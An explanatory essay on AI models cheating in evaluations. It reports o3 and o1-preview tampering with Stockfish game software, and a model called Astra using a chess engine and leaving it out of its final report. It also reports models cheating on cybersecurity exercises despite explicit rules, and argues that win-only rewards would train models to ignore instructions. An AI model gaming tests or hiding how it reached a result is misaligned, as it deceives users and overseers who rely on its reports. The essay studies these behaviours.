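Chess experiments show how hard it can be to tell a misunderstanding from cheating. In 2025, Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they can't beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to interfere in 36% of 123 runs.

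In November 2026, Hoang (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*) repeated a more recent version of the experiment with OpenAI's Astra. The instructions said that the test would measure "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves in all 20 games. It won 19 and drew one, and did not mention the engine in its final report.

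Hoang then wondered what "your ability" covers for a model trained to use tools. The revised instructions didn't forbid the engine, but they linked the phrase "your own ability" to a definition, which said that the decisions must come from the model's own thinking. Astra read the definition in all five games, didn't use the engine, and lost every time.

Five games is a small sample. Even if the true rate of engine use were 45%, five games would show none about one time in twenty. Hoang gathered more evidence while looking for the shortest wording that would still work, trying 41 versions three times each and then testing the five most promising in ten new games each.

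| Wording | Games with an engine |
|---|---|
| "your own reasoning" in place of "your ability", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

This is fairly strong evidence that Astra wasn't determined to win by whatever means it could. A model that knew the engine was forbidden and used it anyway would probably have kept using it. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also found that small changes in wording greatly affected such behaviour.

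A reader, Brendan Long, objected that this does little to reassure users, who need to know before asking that the model will do what they intend. An experimenter can try many phrasings to see which works, but a user usually can't. The objection is reasonable, since most people would assume that a test of chess ability rules out using an engine, just as they would expect a coffee robot not to break the decorations. But it describes a model failing to infer an unstated rule, which calls for a different remedy from a model deliberately breaking a stated one.

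Clear rules don't always prevent cheating either. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating, and four cheated more under the added instructions. Ambiguity may therefore explain much of the cheating under ordinary instructions, but it can't easily explain the cheating that remained under the strictest ones.

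Hoang's experiment also tests an instruction, not a training reward. Astra had already been trained, and the rule that a win scores 1 was only text in the prompt. If a developer trained a model on that score with the clearer instructions, the model would earn 0 when it followed them and lost, and 1 when it ignored them and won with the engine. Training would then favour ignoring those instructions, unless the program that computes the reward also checked where the moves came from.
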